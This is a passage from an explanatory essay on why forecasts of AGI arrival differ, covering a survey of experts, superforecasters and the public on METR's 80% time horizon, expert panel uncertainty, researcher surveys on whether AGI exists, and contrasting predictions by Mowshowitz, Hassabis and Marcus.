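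Forecasters who care about social effects have reason to expect later dates. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, who says "enormous inertia" in the real world will delay complete social change. This argument supports a late date only if the definition of AGI includes that change.

### Forecasters who answered the same question

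A shared definition would remove some of these differences, and surveys that put the same question to many people indicate how many would remain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about METR's 80% time horizon, so all three groups considered the same test and success rate. They roughly agreed about the near future, as the table shows. The last column gives the doubling time implied by each group's two answers, assuming each date means mid-year.

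| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year of 80% success on eight-hour tasks | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | More than 7 years |

The question leaves little room for argument about definitions, so the nine-year gap between the superforecasters' and the public's predictions comes almost entirely from how they extend the trend. Either all three groups expected progress to slow sharply from the recent pace of about four months per doubling, or they answered each question without checking it against the other. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

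Superforecasters sometimes expect slower progress than AI experts do. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI was to soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With so few people, the difference could partly be chance.

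Forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. On the AGI question, the experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming AGI arrives this century. Even under a single definition, the middle half of the probability spans 26 years.

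People given the same vague definition of AGI can disagree even about whether it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October survey of 103 researchers. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. Just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and some respondents may have disagreed about what "a wide range" means.

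Specialists who use terms in much the same way also differ about dates. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had similar ideas of what an "intelligence explosion" would be, but disagreed widely about when and how quickly it would happen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher and has read the same METR report. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and his colleagues think it likely.

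Hassabis and Gary Marcus are much further apart in their predictions. Marcus shares the definition Hassabis gave in January, but says AGI isn't close and won't arrive this decade. Hassabis now expects it by 2028 or 2029. By 2030 it should be clear which of them misjudged the pace of progress, unless they disagree about whether a machine's new theory of physics is as original as Einstein's.
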